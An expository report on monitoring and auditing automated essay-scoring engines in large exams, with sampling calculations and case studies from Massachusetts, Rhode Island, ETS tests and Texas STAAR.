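A control chart can show that the average mark has moved, but not why. A rise could mean that the students wrote better essays or that the engine became more generous. Shuffling the essays solves this within one exam session because every batch then contains a similar mix of students. It does not help if the engine was too generous from the start, because the marks can then be compared only with those from earlier years, when different students answered different questions.

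*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how misleading the comparison can be. In its experiment, twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average mark for the same essays by 133 points, or about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. An analyst who saw only the averages would have concluded that the students had done much worse.

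Adjusting for students' backgrounds helps to a limited extent. In *AQuAA*, Liao, Attali and von Davier describe a system for monitoring a test, and say that the constantly changing mix of test takers makes it hard to decide when an alarm should go off. *Maintaining and monitoring quality of a continuously administered digital assessment* (2022) explains how the system predicts each day's average score from test takers' characteristics and flags days when the difference between the actual and predicted averages is unusual compared with the past 30 days. The same paper reports that background variables explained only 18% of the variation in scores in work by Allalouf and colleagues. Changes that the variables don't capture can still be mistaken for drift, and vice versa.

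Human marks on the same scripts separate the two directly, and a board needs few of them. Suppose it second-marks 500 random essays and the differences between engine and human marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is poor agreement. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.067, so an engine that adds 0.3 on average would produce a difference more than four standard errors from zero. The check takes 42 hours. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, proposed monitoring both engine and human marking over time for this purpose, since human markers can also become more severe or lenient.

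A board that monitors only the correlation between engine and human marks will miss an engine that is uniformly harsh or lenient, because adding 0.3 to every engine mark leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli found that all twelve models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, while the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. The board can detect such differences by comparing average marks.

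Repeated scripts take even less work, because nobody needs to mark them by hand. The board keeps a fixed set of essays and has the engine mark them again at intervals or after an update. The essays haven't changed, so any consistent difference in marks comes from the engine. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 repeated essays were enough to detect four of five changes of model version at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. For the invented exam, about 50 would detect a drift of 0.3 roughly four times in five, if its engine's repeated marks varied as much, relative to the scale, as the noisiest in that study. However, repeated scripts reveal only changes, so they can't show that an engine has always been too generous.

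A board could also repeat some questions from a previous year and mark them the same way as before. If this year's students do no better on those questions than the earlier students did, but their essay marks are higher, the engine may be the cause. English boards write new questions each session, so it is more practical for them to compare essay marks with the same students' marks on questions that people have marked.

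### Why risky scripts give a misleading average

Targeted sampling finds more errors per hour than random sampling if the targeting is good. Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, tested this on data from a six-question spoken English exam taken mainly by Filipino school leavers and adults. They replaced some of the engine's marks with the human marks already on file and counted how many candidates then had the right overall result. One engine alone gave the right result for 66% of candidates. With 10% of its marks replaced, the figure rose to 69% if the answers were chosen at random and 74% if the choice favoured answers whose correction was likely to change the overall result. With 40% replaced, it rose to 78% with random choice and 88% with targeted choice.

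Choosing answers only by how likely the engine was to be wrong did little better than chance, reaching 70% and 80%. This may be because the method used only the error rate for each possible mark, so it treated all answers with the same mark as equally doubtful. A board that plans to rely on low-confidence flags should first check that they distinguish correct marks from incorrect ones.

How far a targeted sample misjudges the engine's overall accuracy depends on how unusual its scripts are. Suppose the engine flags 50,000 of the 500,000 essays, and agrees with human markers on 50% of those and 83.3% of the rest. Its overall agreement is

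$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 83.3\% = 80\%$$

A board that second-marks only the flagged essays will see 50%, and it can't correct that figure because it knows nothing about the other 450,000. Singla and colleagues therefore call their targeted samples "not a good fit for estimation" and draw a separate sample for estimation. They found that 200 candidates were enough for this sample.

The solution is to give every script some chance of selection and reweight the results. If people second-mark all the flagged essays and a random 1,000 of the rest, each of those 1,000 represents 450 essays. The weighted estimate of overall agreement is then correct on average, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Marking the extra 1,000 essays adds only 83 hours to the 4,200 needed for the flagged ones, so there is little reason to leave them out.

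### Scripts near the cut score

An error of one mark matters most to students close to the cut score. Suppose the differences between engine and human marks average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the engine's mark before rounding is $d$ marks from the cut score, the chance that a human mark would fall on the other side is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{d}{1.5}\right)$$

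where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 1 mark, for example, $d/1.5$ is 0.67, and a normal variable exceeds 0.67 about 25% of the time. The chance falls quickly with distance, particularly for a better engine.

| Distance from cut score | Chance of a changed result, standard deviation 1.5 | Chance of a changed result, standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 marks | 37% | 31% |
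| 1 mark | 25% | 16% |
| 2 marks | 9% | 2% |
| 3 marks | 2% | 0.1% |

An engine with a standard deviation of 1.5 is fairly weak. If engine and human marks have the same average and spread, its QWK would be about 0.56, well short of 0.70. It is also much worse than the engine with 80% agreement in the earlier examples, whose standard deviation would be under 0.5 if the remaining 20% of marks were each only one out. Sunkavalli puts the typical difference between two trained human markers at about 13% of the mark range, which would be 0.9 marks here. The best language model on the Brazilian essays differed from the human marks by 16.5%, or about 1.2 marks, and newer models may do better.

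With a standard deviation of 1.5, a human mark would change the result for about 120,000 of the 500,000 students. Even two trained examiners would disagree about passing or failing for roughly one student in six, because the result depends on a single essay and the cut score is at the average, where scores are most concentrated.

If the board sends human markers the 30% of essays nearest the cut score, they will find about 63,000 of the 120,000 changed results. A random 30% would find 36,000. Second marking near the cut score is the better use of the same hours if the aim is to give more students the right grade.

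Sending the 30% of essays nearest the cut score to human readers does not help the 1,000 students whose second pages went missing. Those 30% have engine marks between about 3.4 and 4.6, while the damaged essays all have marks of 3 or less, so no human reads them. The method relies on the engine's mark being roughly right, so it can miss the scripts with the worst errors.

The formula is also wrong if the engine is consistently harsh or lenient. If it is 1 mark too harsh, a student 1 mark below the cut score has a 50% chance of deserving to pass, not 25%. Using a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, Sunkavalli found that 56% of all essays passed on their human marks but failed on the marks of one particularly severe model. Correcting the model's average severity with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. A single correction may not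 be enough, because on some sets of essays the models' severity varied with the quality of the writing.

A real GCSE also has several grade boundaries, so more students are close to one. But the grade depends on many answers, and random errors partly cancel when the board adds up the marks. Adding up the marks can make systematic harshness a bigger problem, because it does not cancel.

### What the work costs

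Second-marking all 500,000 essays takes 500,000 × 5 minutes, or about 41,700 hours. If each examiner can work 140 hours over four weeks, the board needs about 300 examiners. Marking 30% takes 12,500 hours and about 90 examiners, and 10% takes 4,200 hours and 30 examiners. If engine and human marks differ on 20% of essays and each of those goes to a third marker to resolve the disagreement, full second marking needs another 8,300 hours.

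Distribution monitoring needs no second marking, but people may still have to prepare the engine for each new question. If preparation requires 3,000 essays with two human marks each, examiners must give 6,000 marks, which takes 500 hours. That is a small amount of work for an exam with half a million entries. For one with 6,000 entries, it is as much work as second-marking every essay, and for a smaller exam monitoring would save no human work. A prompted language model may need much less preparation. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays gave most of the improvement that calibration could achieve, and double-marking 100 essays takes 17 hours.

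The hours in the table cover only second marking, not preparation, third marks, analysts' time or any search that follows a discovery.

| Design | 1,000 essays each lose 4 marks | Fault in 20 essays | Every essay gains 0.3 marks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-mark every essay | Finds all 1,000 | Finds all 20 | Detects it | 41,700 |
| Second-mark a random 30% | Finds about 300 | Under 0.1% chance of missing all 20 | Detects it | 12,500 |
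| Second-mark the 30% nearest the cut score | Finds none | Finds only those with engine marks near the cut score | Detects it in the scripts read, but needs other scripts to confirm it elsewhere | 12,500 |
| Second-mark a random 10% | Finds about 100 | 12% chance of missing all 20 | Detects it | 4,200 |
| Second-mark essays far below the rest of the student's paper | Finds about 500 | Finds those with large enough errors | Not designed to detect it | 300 |
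| Second-mark a random 500 | 63% chance of finding at least one | 98% chance of missing all 20 | Detects it | 42 |
| Monitor score distributions only | Misses it unless the errors fall in the same batch | Misses it | May raise an alarm, but cannot separate drift from a change in the students | 0 |

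## Exams in which people mark every script as well

In the calculations above, we assumed that second markers are always right. In a real exam, a board with two different marks for an essay has to choose between them without knowing which is right. How much the second mark helps depends on the rule the board uses to choose.

### Two designs in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education runs the state's MCAS school tests. Each English essay gets one mark for developing ideas, out of 4 or 5 depending on the school grade, and another out of 3 for grammar and other conventions. According to the department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, an automated scoring engine and a person each mark every essay in grade 10, when students are about sixteen. In grades 3 to 8, the engine marks first and people then mark 10% of the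 essays as well. Any essay the engine cannot score goes to a person.

DESE gives no reason for treating the grades differently, but it did so before it began using the engine as it does now. Massachusetts DESE's *2023 Next-Generation MCAS and MCAS-Alt Technical Report* shows that two people marked every high-school answer that year, while only 10% of answers in the lower grades got a second mark. The engine has since replaced one of the two human markers in grade 10, which halves the human marking there. In the lower grades, people marked first in 2023 and the engine gave the second mark on the 10% sample, but those roles are now reversed.

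Under the 2023 rules, if two marks differed by one, a grade 10 student got the higher mark and a younger student got the first mark. If they differed by more, a scoring leader read the essay and the leader's mark replaced both. The two people differed by one on 33% of grade 10 ideas marks, so taking the higher mark raised the average by about 0.16 of a mark compared with using one marker alone.

It is unclear whether DESE kept this rule when the engine replaced one of the people. If it did, and the human mark is right, the student gains a mark when the engine is one mark too generous but loses nothing when it is one mark too harsh.

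### Rhode Island's changing 10%

Rhode Island licenses the Massachusetts tests for grades 3 to 8 and has published more recent figures. According to the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2024 RICAS Technical Report*, Pearson's engine marked every essay and people marked a random 10% blind. The table compares exact agreement in Rhode Island with the 2023 figures from Massachusetts, on the same mark scales.

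| Exam | First and second marker | Ideas (0–5) | Conventions (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts grade 10, 2023 | Person, person | 66% | 79% |
| Massachusetts grades 6–8, 2023 | Person, engine | 64–70% | 69–74% |
| Rhode Island grades 6–8, 2024 | Engine, person | 70–80% | 77–82% |

The engine agreed with human markers about as often as human markers agreed with each other, though the two comparisons involved different students and questions. Every grade 10 essay now gets one mark from the engine and one from a person, but figures for these marks do not appear to be public.

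Large disagreements were uncommon in Rhode Island. Between 1.3% and 3.9% of the double-marked essays in grades 5 to 8 needed a third mark. The rate was highest in grade 6, where people second-marked about 1,860 essays. If people had also marked the other 90% and large disagreements were as common, roughly 650 more grade 6 essays would have gone to a scoring leader.

Under Rhode Island's rules, students also received the higher mark when the two marks differed by one. As written, this favours students in the sample. In grade 6, the two marks for ideas differed by one on 22% of double-marked essays. If the human marker gave the higher mark half the time, about one in nine sampled students gained a mark by being picked. Oxford's rule against changing individual marks on the basis of a sample exists to prevent this.

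The design changed in 2025, when Measurement Incorporated took over the marking with its own engine, Project Essay Grade. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) explains that the engine's mark is final for the 90% of essays on which it has the highest confidence. Expert markers give the final mark for the other 10%. Markers also see essays with condition codes, such as off-topic or copied work, and any that suggest a student is in crisis. Massachusetts and Rhode Island answers go into one pool for marking, so the 10% that DESE describes may well be these low-confidence essays rather than a random sample.

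This design produces no pairs of engine and human marks, so the report gives no figure for how often they agree on essays in the live exam. The states lost that check the same year a technical fault gave about 1,400 Massachusetts essays the wrong score.

The 2025 agreement figures come instead from validation before the exam, on about 280 to 310 trial essays per question. QWK ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 between engine and human marks, and from 0.77 to 0.96 between two people's marks. The report describes a model as valid when it agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other, but the limits allowed its QWK to be up to 0.10 lower. Half of the 20 models were below the human figure. Most were only slightly below, but one grade 8 model was close to the limit, at 0.80 against 0.89 for two people. A board that relied on this engine for most of its final marks would have good reason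 to second-mark a random sample of essays on that question.

### e-rater as a check and as a contributor

ETS has combined its e-rater engine with human markers in two ways on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), where essays are marked from 0 to 6. In the first, ETS used e-rater's mark only to check the human mark and never counted it towards the result (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). One person marked the essay, and that mark stood unless e-rater's differed too much. If it did, a second person marked the essay and ETS averaged the two human marks.

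PowerScore, a test-preparation company, wrote that this design began in 2008 and that the threshold was half a mark. In another post, it wrote that people still decided every official writing score in 2015.

At ETS, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of a faulty check in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* by deliberately biasing the engine to imitate one trained on a weaker group of test takers. The need for adjudication rose by between 5% and 8%, yet agreement on the overall writing score improved, probably because a biased engine disagrees with people more often, which sends more essays to a second person. A bad engine used in this way creates extra work for examiners but does little harm to the marks.

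In the second method, e-rater's mark counted towards the score. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for replacing the check with a score that combined human and engine marks, after comparing six ways of calculating that score on six samples of essays. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* gives the rule for the older GRE, which had two essays. If the human and engine marks "closely agree", the essay gets the average of the two. Otherwise, a second person marks the essay and the two human marks are averaged. PrepScholar doesn't state how close the marks had to be.

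Averaging reduces random error, but it also adds some of the engine's bias to the mark. Suppose a person gives an essay 3 and e-rater gives it 3.4. The mark stays at 3 if e-rater is used only as a check, but becomes 3.2 if the two are averaged. If e-rater marks every student who writes in a certain style 0.4 too high, averaging raises all their marks by 0.2, and the human and e-rater marks are always too close to trigger an alert. This matters for ETS because e-rater's average marks for some demographic groups have differed noticeably from human ones.

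ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error* (2026) gives standard errors at different score levels for the GRE's verbal and quantitative sections, but not for writing. Even with that figure, measuring how much e-rater helps would require comparing the same essays marked with and without it. Some of the error in any writing score comes from how well a student happens to write on the topic set, which a second marker cannot remove.

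### What the GRE and TOEFL do in 2026

It is unclear which method ETS uses now. ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (2026–27) says that essay marking includes a score from e-rater, but mentions neither a human marker nor a rule for combining marks. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* adds that content experts review all the essays, though this seems to be a check for copying. The admissions company Inspira Advantage (2026) still describes the averaging rule. That may be right, but ETS's guides do not confirm it.

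It is also unclear whether people still mark every response on the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Traditionally, a person and an engine both did. TOEFL Resources, an independent blog, found an ETS document stating that AI "manages most of the scoring" while people review a sample. The blog later added that, according to reliable sources, nothing had changed. It would be worth asking ETS how many responses a person marks before citing either test as a precedent for AI marking.

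The ACT, an American college admissions test, is a better documented example. Wood, Nam and Li (2026) say in *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* that the test's marking engine has given one of the two marks for writing since October 2022, at first only for international students and by the end of 2023 also in the digital version of the national test.

### One disagreement under each rule

Suppose the engine gives an essay 4 and a person gives it 2. Under some rules, a second person also marks the essay, and that mark might support the first person's, fall between the two, or support the engine's.

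| Rule | Next person gives 2 | Next person gives 3 | Next person gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts: a scoring leader's mark replaces both | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e-rater as check: average the two human marks | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| e-rater as contributor: the marks are too far apart, so average the two human marks | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Average engine and human, with no further reading | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rhode Island 2025, low-confidence essay: the human mark is final | 2 | 2 | 2 |
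| Rhode Island 2025, any other essay: the engine's mark is final | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last column, if the essay deserves 4, the engine was right and the first person was wrong. ETS's rules correct only half of that person's error because they keep that person's mark in the average. The Massachusetts rule corrects all of it, but depends entirely on the scoring leader. In an example from Massachusetts DESE, two people award 4 and 2, the leader awards 1, and the student gets 1. If the leader is wrong in such a case, both of the overruled marks were closer to the correct one.

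In Rhode Island's 2025 design, no person would normally have marked the essay in the bottom row, so nobody would have known about the disagreement.

### Independent errors and shared ones

A second mark is most useful when its errors have nothing to do with those of the first. If each marker's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between the two markers' errors is $\rho$, the error in the average of the two marks has a standard deviation of

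$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 mark and the errors are independent, averaging the two marks reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.71 marks. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, it is still 0.95 marks, so the second mark makes the result hardly any more precise.

The same applies to finding errors. Suppose an engine and a person each give seriously wrong marks to 100 essays out of 1,000 and mark the rest correctly. If their errors are independent, the person will correctly mark about 90 of the 100 essays the engine got wrong, and comparing the marks will expose those 90 errors. Now suppose the engine learned from people who undervalue unconventional arguments, so that it and the person give the same wrong mark to 80 essays. The comparison then exposes only 20 of the engine's errors, but exact agreement rises from about 81% to 96%, so the system would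 seem much better to anyone judging it by agreement.

Marking engines can pick up biases that human markers share, because they are built to predict human marks. Measurement Incorporated aims for 2,000 human-marked essays per question, calculates about 850 measurements of each essay's language, and combines the models that best predict the human marks. The quirks of individual markers should largely cancel out over so many essays, which makes the engine a reasonable check on one tired or careless person. But if most of the markers reward length, a model that rewards length will predict their marks best.

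A human second mark is therefore most useful for catching errors that people do not make. For example, ETS found that e-rater gave AI-written essays higher marks than human markers did, because it was trained on human writing, in which polished language usually accompanies good ideas. A person reading such an essay can see that the argument is weak.

### What agreement figures leave out

Two matching marks may both be wrong, so a board needs other evidence of what the essays deserve, such as seeds, which are answers with marks agreed in advance. In 2023 Massachusetts compared its engine and its human markers on seeds for ten essay questions. When marking ideas, the engine matched the agreed mark more often than the human markers did on six questions, equally often on two and less often on two. On one grade 8 question, the engine matched it 96% of the time and the human markers 78%.

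These results favour the engine, and they are better evidence than agreement alone. However, each question had only 43 to 136 seeds, and seeds tend to be clear examples of a given mark. The Rhode Island Department of Education explains that good seeds were scarce at the highest marks because few responses solidly met the criteria for those marks. The seeds probably include too few original or borderline essays, for which a second opinion matters most.

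Published records also rarely show how many final marks double marking improved. In Massachusetts in 2023, two people marked each of about 137,000 grade 10 essays. Their marks for ideas differed by more than one point on about 1,500 essays, which went to a scoring leader. They differed by exactly one point on about 44,000, and those students received the higher mark. These figures show only how often each rule applied. Some of the 44,000 students will have received a mark that was too high, and some of the 91,000 matching pairs of marks will have been wrong.

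A board could measure the improvement by having senior examiners re-mark a random sample of essays blind, including essays on which the engine and the person agreed. It could then compare the final marks with those the engine or the person would have given alone.

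## Random and flagged samples: records from Texas

Rhode Island's 2025 design sends people only the essays its engine is most likely to get wrong, so nobody learns how well it marks the other 90%. Texas also sends people a random sample. Its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), run from grade 3, when students are eight or nine, into high school. In spring 2024, Cambium Assessment's engine gave the first mark to every written answer in the English-language reading and language arts tests, and people marked more than a quarter of them again. The Texas Education Agency published Cambium's account of its methods and results in *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

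Each of the eight tests had three written questions. One asked students to rewrite a sentence or two, for 1 mark. Another asked about a reading passage, for 2 marks. The third was an essay, with up to 6 marks for ideas and 4 for conventions such as grammar. The essay marks were the sum of two readers' marks, so each reader gave up to 3 for ideas and 2 for conventions.

### The route to a human marker

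The software first checks whether a student's essay contains anything to mark. An essay gets an automatic zero, without being marked by a person, if it is blank, shorter than nine words, a refusal such as "I don't know", mainly in Spanish, mainly the same text repeated, or at least 80% copied from the passage, question or directions.

An essay that passes these checks has a one-in-ten chance of being picked at random for human marking. Among the rest, those to which the engine attaches a condition code go to expert markers. It attaches these codes to unusual essays, such as those full of words that were not in its training scripts, or very short ones that it has given more than the minimum mark. Essays on which the engine's confidence is below the 10th percentile also go to human markers.

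The human markers do not see the engine's mark, and their mark is final. Two people mark each essay in the random and low-confidence groups. If they differ by more than one mark on ideas or on conventions, an expert also marks the essay, and double the expert's mark replaces the sum of theirs. One person marks each short answer that goes to people. A second person also marks 25% of these answers, and an expert settles any difference.

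This saves Texas from having to decide how to combine engine and human marks, but it leaves an available check unused. When one person marks a short answer and the engine gives it a different mark, nothing further happens. Sending those answers to a second person would catch some of the human markers' mistakes.

| Route | Answers and essays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
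| People, condition code | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| People, low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| No person | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

The engine alone marked 71.8% of the 9,690,388 answers and essays, so people marked the other 28.2%. Cambium's introduction puts the engine-only share at 72.2%, but its tables and a later page give 71.8%.

### How the low-confidence flag works

The engine has two models for each set of marks. For essays, one model learned to predict the first reader's marks and the other the second reader's. Each gives a probability $p$ to every possible mark, and the engine combines them to find the most likely total $t$:

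$$P(\text{total} = t) = \sum_a p_1(a)\,p_2(t-a)$$

Suppose that for conventions the first model gives probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% to marks of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives 10%, 50% and 40%. A total of 3 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 39%, and a total of 2 has 37%. The engine awards 3, the most likely total, even though the other totals have a combined probability of 61%.

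The confidence model is meant to pick out close calls like this one. To build it, Cambium takes scripts that people have marked but that the engine did not learn from, and records a 1 if the engine matched the final human mark and a 0 if it did not. A probit regression then estimates the chance of a match from the pattern of the engine's outputs, $x_1$ to $x_k$:

$$P(\text{match}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)$$

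Here $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and the regression finds the weights $\beta$ that best fit the record of matches and misses. For essays, Cambium does this separately for ideas and conventions, puts the two results on a common scale and adds them. Cambium sets the threshold so that a tenth of the scripts used for this work would fall below it. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), low-confidence answers are often on the border between two marks.

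This is a better basis for routing than the probability a language model attaches to its next word, because the weights come from real matches with human marks. But the threshold is relative, so it flags about a tenth of the scripts however well the engine marks that question, and a board could not use the number of flags to judge the engine.

### Retraining on the year's own scripts

Before the exam, Cambium trained the engine on answers from trials in 2022 and 2023. It later retrained every model on human marks from the spring 2024 random sample and had the new version mark everything again. Students may write differently in a real exam than in a trial, and human markers may apply the mark scheme slightly differently from year to year. The state's technical advisers had recommended retraining after a study of the 2023 tests.

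Retraining on live scripts could appeal to English boards, which rarely try out their questions first. But if the year's human markers have become harsher, the retrained engine will too, and their marks will still agree. Only seeds or old scripts with established marks would reveal the change.

Cambium also had little time to retrain the engine. Students took the tests between 7 and 19 April, and Cambium retrained it a few days later, when it could use only 28.8% of the random sample for short answers and 17.4% for essays. For the grade 10 essay, Cambium had 2,515 scripts and used 70% of them, about 1,760, for training. The retrained engine marked some 310,000 essays that no person read.

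Those early scripts were also atypical. The two human markers had agreed on most of them, probably because disagreements take longer to settle. So the engine learned mainly from scripts whose marks were clear, and Cambium used scripts from the same batch to set the new confidence threshold.

The routing figures suggest that this mattered. Low confidence accounts for 16.4% of the total rather than 10% because the old and new versions each flagged scripts. If each had flagged only a tenth, together they could have flagged at most a fifth, but 24.3% of grade 7 essays went to people for low confidence. At least one version must have flagged well over a tenth of those essays, which we would expect if the scripts used to set the threshold were easier than the rest. The version trained on trial answers could also be responsible.

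### How often the engine matched people

On short answers in the random sample, the engine and a human marker gave the same mark 87.1% of the time, while two human markers did so 84.8% of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.86 between the engine and a human marker and 0.82 between two human markers. The table shows exact agreement by question type, averaged from the Texas Education Agency's figures for each question.

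| Marks | Random sample: engine and person | Random sample: two people | Low confidence: engine and person | Low confidence: two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-mark answers | 96% | 94% | 85% | 88% |
| Two-mark answers | 79% | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| Essay ideas, out of 6 | 54% | – | 38% | – |
| Essay conventions, out of 4 | 58% | – | 38% | – |

The final essay mark has no human comparison because it combines two readers' marks, and a fair comparison would need four readers. Cambium could still compare each of its two models with a single reader. On all eight essays, for both ideas and conventions, one model matched its reader more often than the two readers matched each other.

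QWK for the essays ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, which looks better than 54% agreement because most of the differences were of a single mark, and QWK penalises those lightly. Still, about one ideas mark in ten differed from the human mark by two or more, and in grade 6 more than one in eight did.

The comparison is also slightly biased towards the engine. The random sample includes scripts used for retraining, so the engine had already learned from about a fifth of the short answers and an eighth of the essays. The engine is also compared with final human marks, which include corrections by experts, whereas the figures for two people compare uncorrected marks. Cambium reported separate results for scripts held back from training, but those scripts came from the easier early batch, so neither set of results gives an unbiased estimate. A lead of 2.3 percentage points is too small to show that the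 engine marks short answers better than people do.

Because the sample is random, it also gives a good estimate of the marks people would have given if they had marked everything. On the grade 3 reading question, final marks averaged 0.87, against 0.81 for the human marks in the sample. Over 342,000 answers, that is roughly 20,000 extra marks. Grade 10 essays scored about 0.2 of a mark out of 10 higher than they would have with human marking, and grade 6 essays about 0.1 lower. These differences were all within Cambium's limits, but they would matter to students close to a cut score.

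### What the flags caught and missed

The scripts flagged for low confidence were harder to mark. The engine agreed with human markers on 72.5% of the flagged short answers, 15 percentage points lower than in the random sample. Human markers also agreed with each other less often, on 78.9% of the flagged answers. A single human mark is therefore less reliable on a flagged script than usual, and a second human mark is more useful.

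For essays in the low-confidence group, QWK between engine and human marks ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. Part of the fall is a statistical effect, because these essays bunch towards the middle of the scale and QWK tends to be lower when marks vary less. Exact agreement also fell sharply, and on grade 10 conventions the engine matched the human mark only 27% of the time and was at least two marks out 30% of the time.

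Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of what the flag missed. If automatic zeros and scripts sent to people for other reasons are excluded, the flag picked out about 19% of short answers, which contained about 40% of the mismatches between engine and human marks. It picked out 21% of essays, which contained about 39% of the cases where the two marks for ideas differed by two or more. The flag therefore caught about twice as many mismatches as choosing the same number of scripts at random would have, but missed about 60% of the mismatches.

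By the same rough calculation, the engine's ideas mark was at least two points away from what people would have given on 7% to 8% of the essays it marked alone. It marked nearly two million essays alone, so around 150,000 students were affected. Some of those human marks would also have been wrong.

Expert marking was more useful for some condition codes than for others. Experts gave zero to 97–100% of the roughly 65,000 scripts full of unfamiliar words, so sending these to people changed very little. Another code covered about 30,000 essays with unusual engine marks, and these did need expert marking. In grade 6, experts gave 48% of these essays zero for ideas, but they gave 14% a mark of 5 or 6 out of 6.

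Cambium suggests that Texas might stop sending scripts with unfamiliar words to people. That would save a lot of expert time, but around 50 third-graders would wrongly get zero for ideas in a year like 2024. A cautious board would still have people read some of these scripts, because a sudden rise in unfamiliar words might be the first sign of a technical fault.

### Results for groups of students

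Cambium checked the random sample separately for girls and boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students, and students learning English. Each group had at least 3,682 students on every question, enough to estimate exact agreement to within about 1.6 percentage points.

On one-mark answers and essays, the engine met Cambium's limits for every group. On one of the eight two-mark questions, it missed them for boys and for students learning English. Its marks for essay ideas were slightly too high, by between 0.02 and 0.04 of a standard deviation across all groups. On the grade 3 reading question, its marks were too high by 0.15 of a standard deviation for White students and 0.11 for Black students.

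This is only partly reassuring. The Texas Education Agency's tables have no separate results for students with disabilities, whose writing may differ most from the scripts used to train the engine. The method also cannot detect a bias that human markers share.

### The daily alarms

During the exam, Cambium produced four monitoring reports every day and shared them with the state. One counted the scripts sent to people by each route and the human marks that had come back. The other three depended on second marking, because they gave the agreement between engine and human marks. One of these covered the random sample, and the other two covered each of the three routes, with more detail on low-confidence scripts.

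Cambium treats a short-answer question as performing poorly if the engine's exact agreement with people is more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people, if its QWK is more than 0.10 below theirs, or if the SMD exceeds 0.15 in either direction. Essays have no comparable human figure, so Cambium uses a minimum QWK of 0.70 and the same SMD limit.

The essay limits are too loose to be much use. On low-confidence essays in grades 7 and 8, the engine's ideas marks matched human marks only about 40% of the time, yet QWK was 0.72 and 0.76 and the SMD was close to zero. If the engine had marked every essay in those grades this badly, its ideas marks would still have been within the limits.

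Whether an alarm goes off can also depend on which scripts are in the sample. On one grade 10 two-mark question, the engine's agreement with people was 7.1 points below the human figure on the scripts held back from training, which is outside the limit. On the full random sample it was 4.6 points below, which is within the limit. Cambium says its estimates during the exam showed the engine doing well on every question. No person checked the marks that about 340,000 students received for the two-mark question.

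The agency told the Austin Chronicle that if an engine does not match human marking closely enough, it pauses the marking, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores all affected answers. This clearly answers Williamson's question about what a board should do when it finds a fault. However, rescoring by the engine helps only if the reprogramming has fixed the problem.

### Zeros that no person checked

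About 10% of essays, or some 320,000, received an automatic zero. In grade 3, nearly 16% did. Most of these marks must be right, since an eight-word essay could hardly earn anything. The rule on copying, which gave zero to about 125,000 essays, is more debatable, because a student who quotes at length might still have written a few good sentences.

The random sample did not cover essays given automatic zeros. It contained 8.5% of grade 3 essays instead of 10%, and in every grade it matched a tenth of the essays left after the automatic zeros. The 2024 results therefore cannot show how many of those zeros were wrong, though the state used data from 2023 when it chose the rules.

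Checking the zeros would take very little work. If people read a random 1,000 of the 320,000 answers scored zero and found none that deserved a mark, the state could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1,000 of the zeros were wrong.

Cambium concluded that the design provides "accurate, reliable, and fair scoring", but it was assessing its own engine. It published enough detail for others to find the weaknesses, but it also chose the samples and limits. A bill in the Texas Legislature (2025) proposed that an evaluator with no ties to the state agency or the engine's developers certify such systems. It would be sensible for any exam board to set the same condition.

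### How much Texas saves

Texas redesigned its tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency expected the engine to save $15 million to $20 million a year on human markers. The agency later told the Austin Chronicle that the net saving from 2023 to 2024 was about $9.8 million, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. The newspapers disagree about whether Texas used to hire 6,000 markers or about 15,000, but both accounts imply a cut of around two-thirds.

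Tests in Spanish produce no such saving, because people mark all of them.

### What has changed since 2024

The basic design was still in place in 2025, when computers alone scored about three-quarters of written answers, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Texas does not appear to have published an evaluation for 2025 or 2026 like the one for 2024, so it is unclear whether the problems with retraining continued.

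The main change came in December 2025, when the Texas Education Agency (2026) began having essays automatically marked again if the student's total is within one point of the next performance level. People do this re-marking, according to the agency's notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* (2025) makes this re-marking compulsory from 2027–28 and free for districts, but the agency started early. Districts receive both the original and the new mark for each student (Texas Education Agency, *Additional STAAR Reports*).

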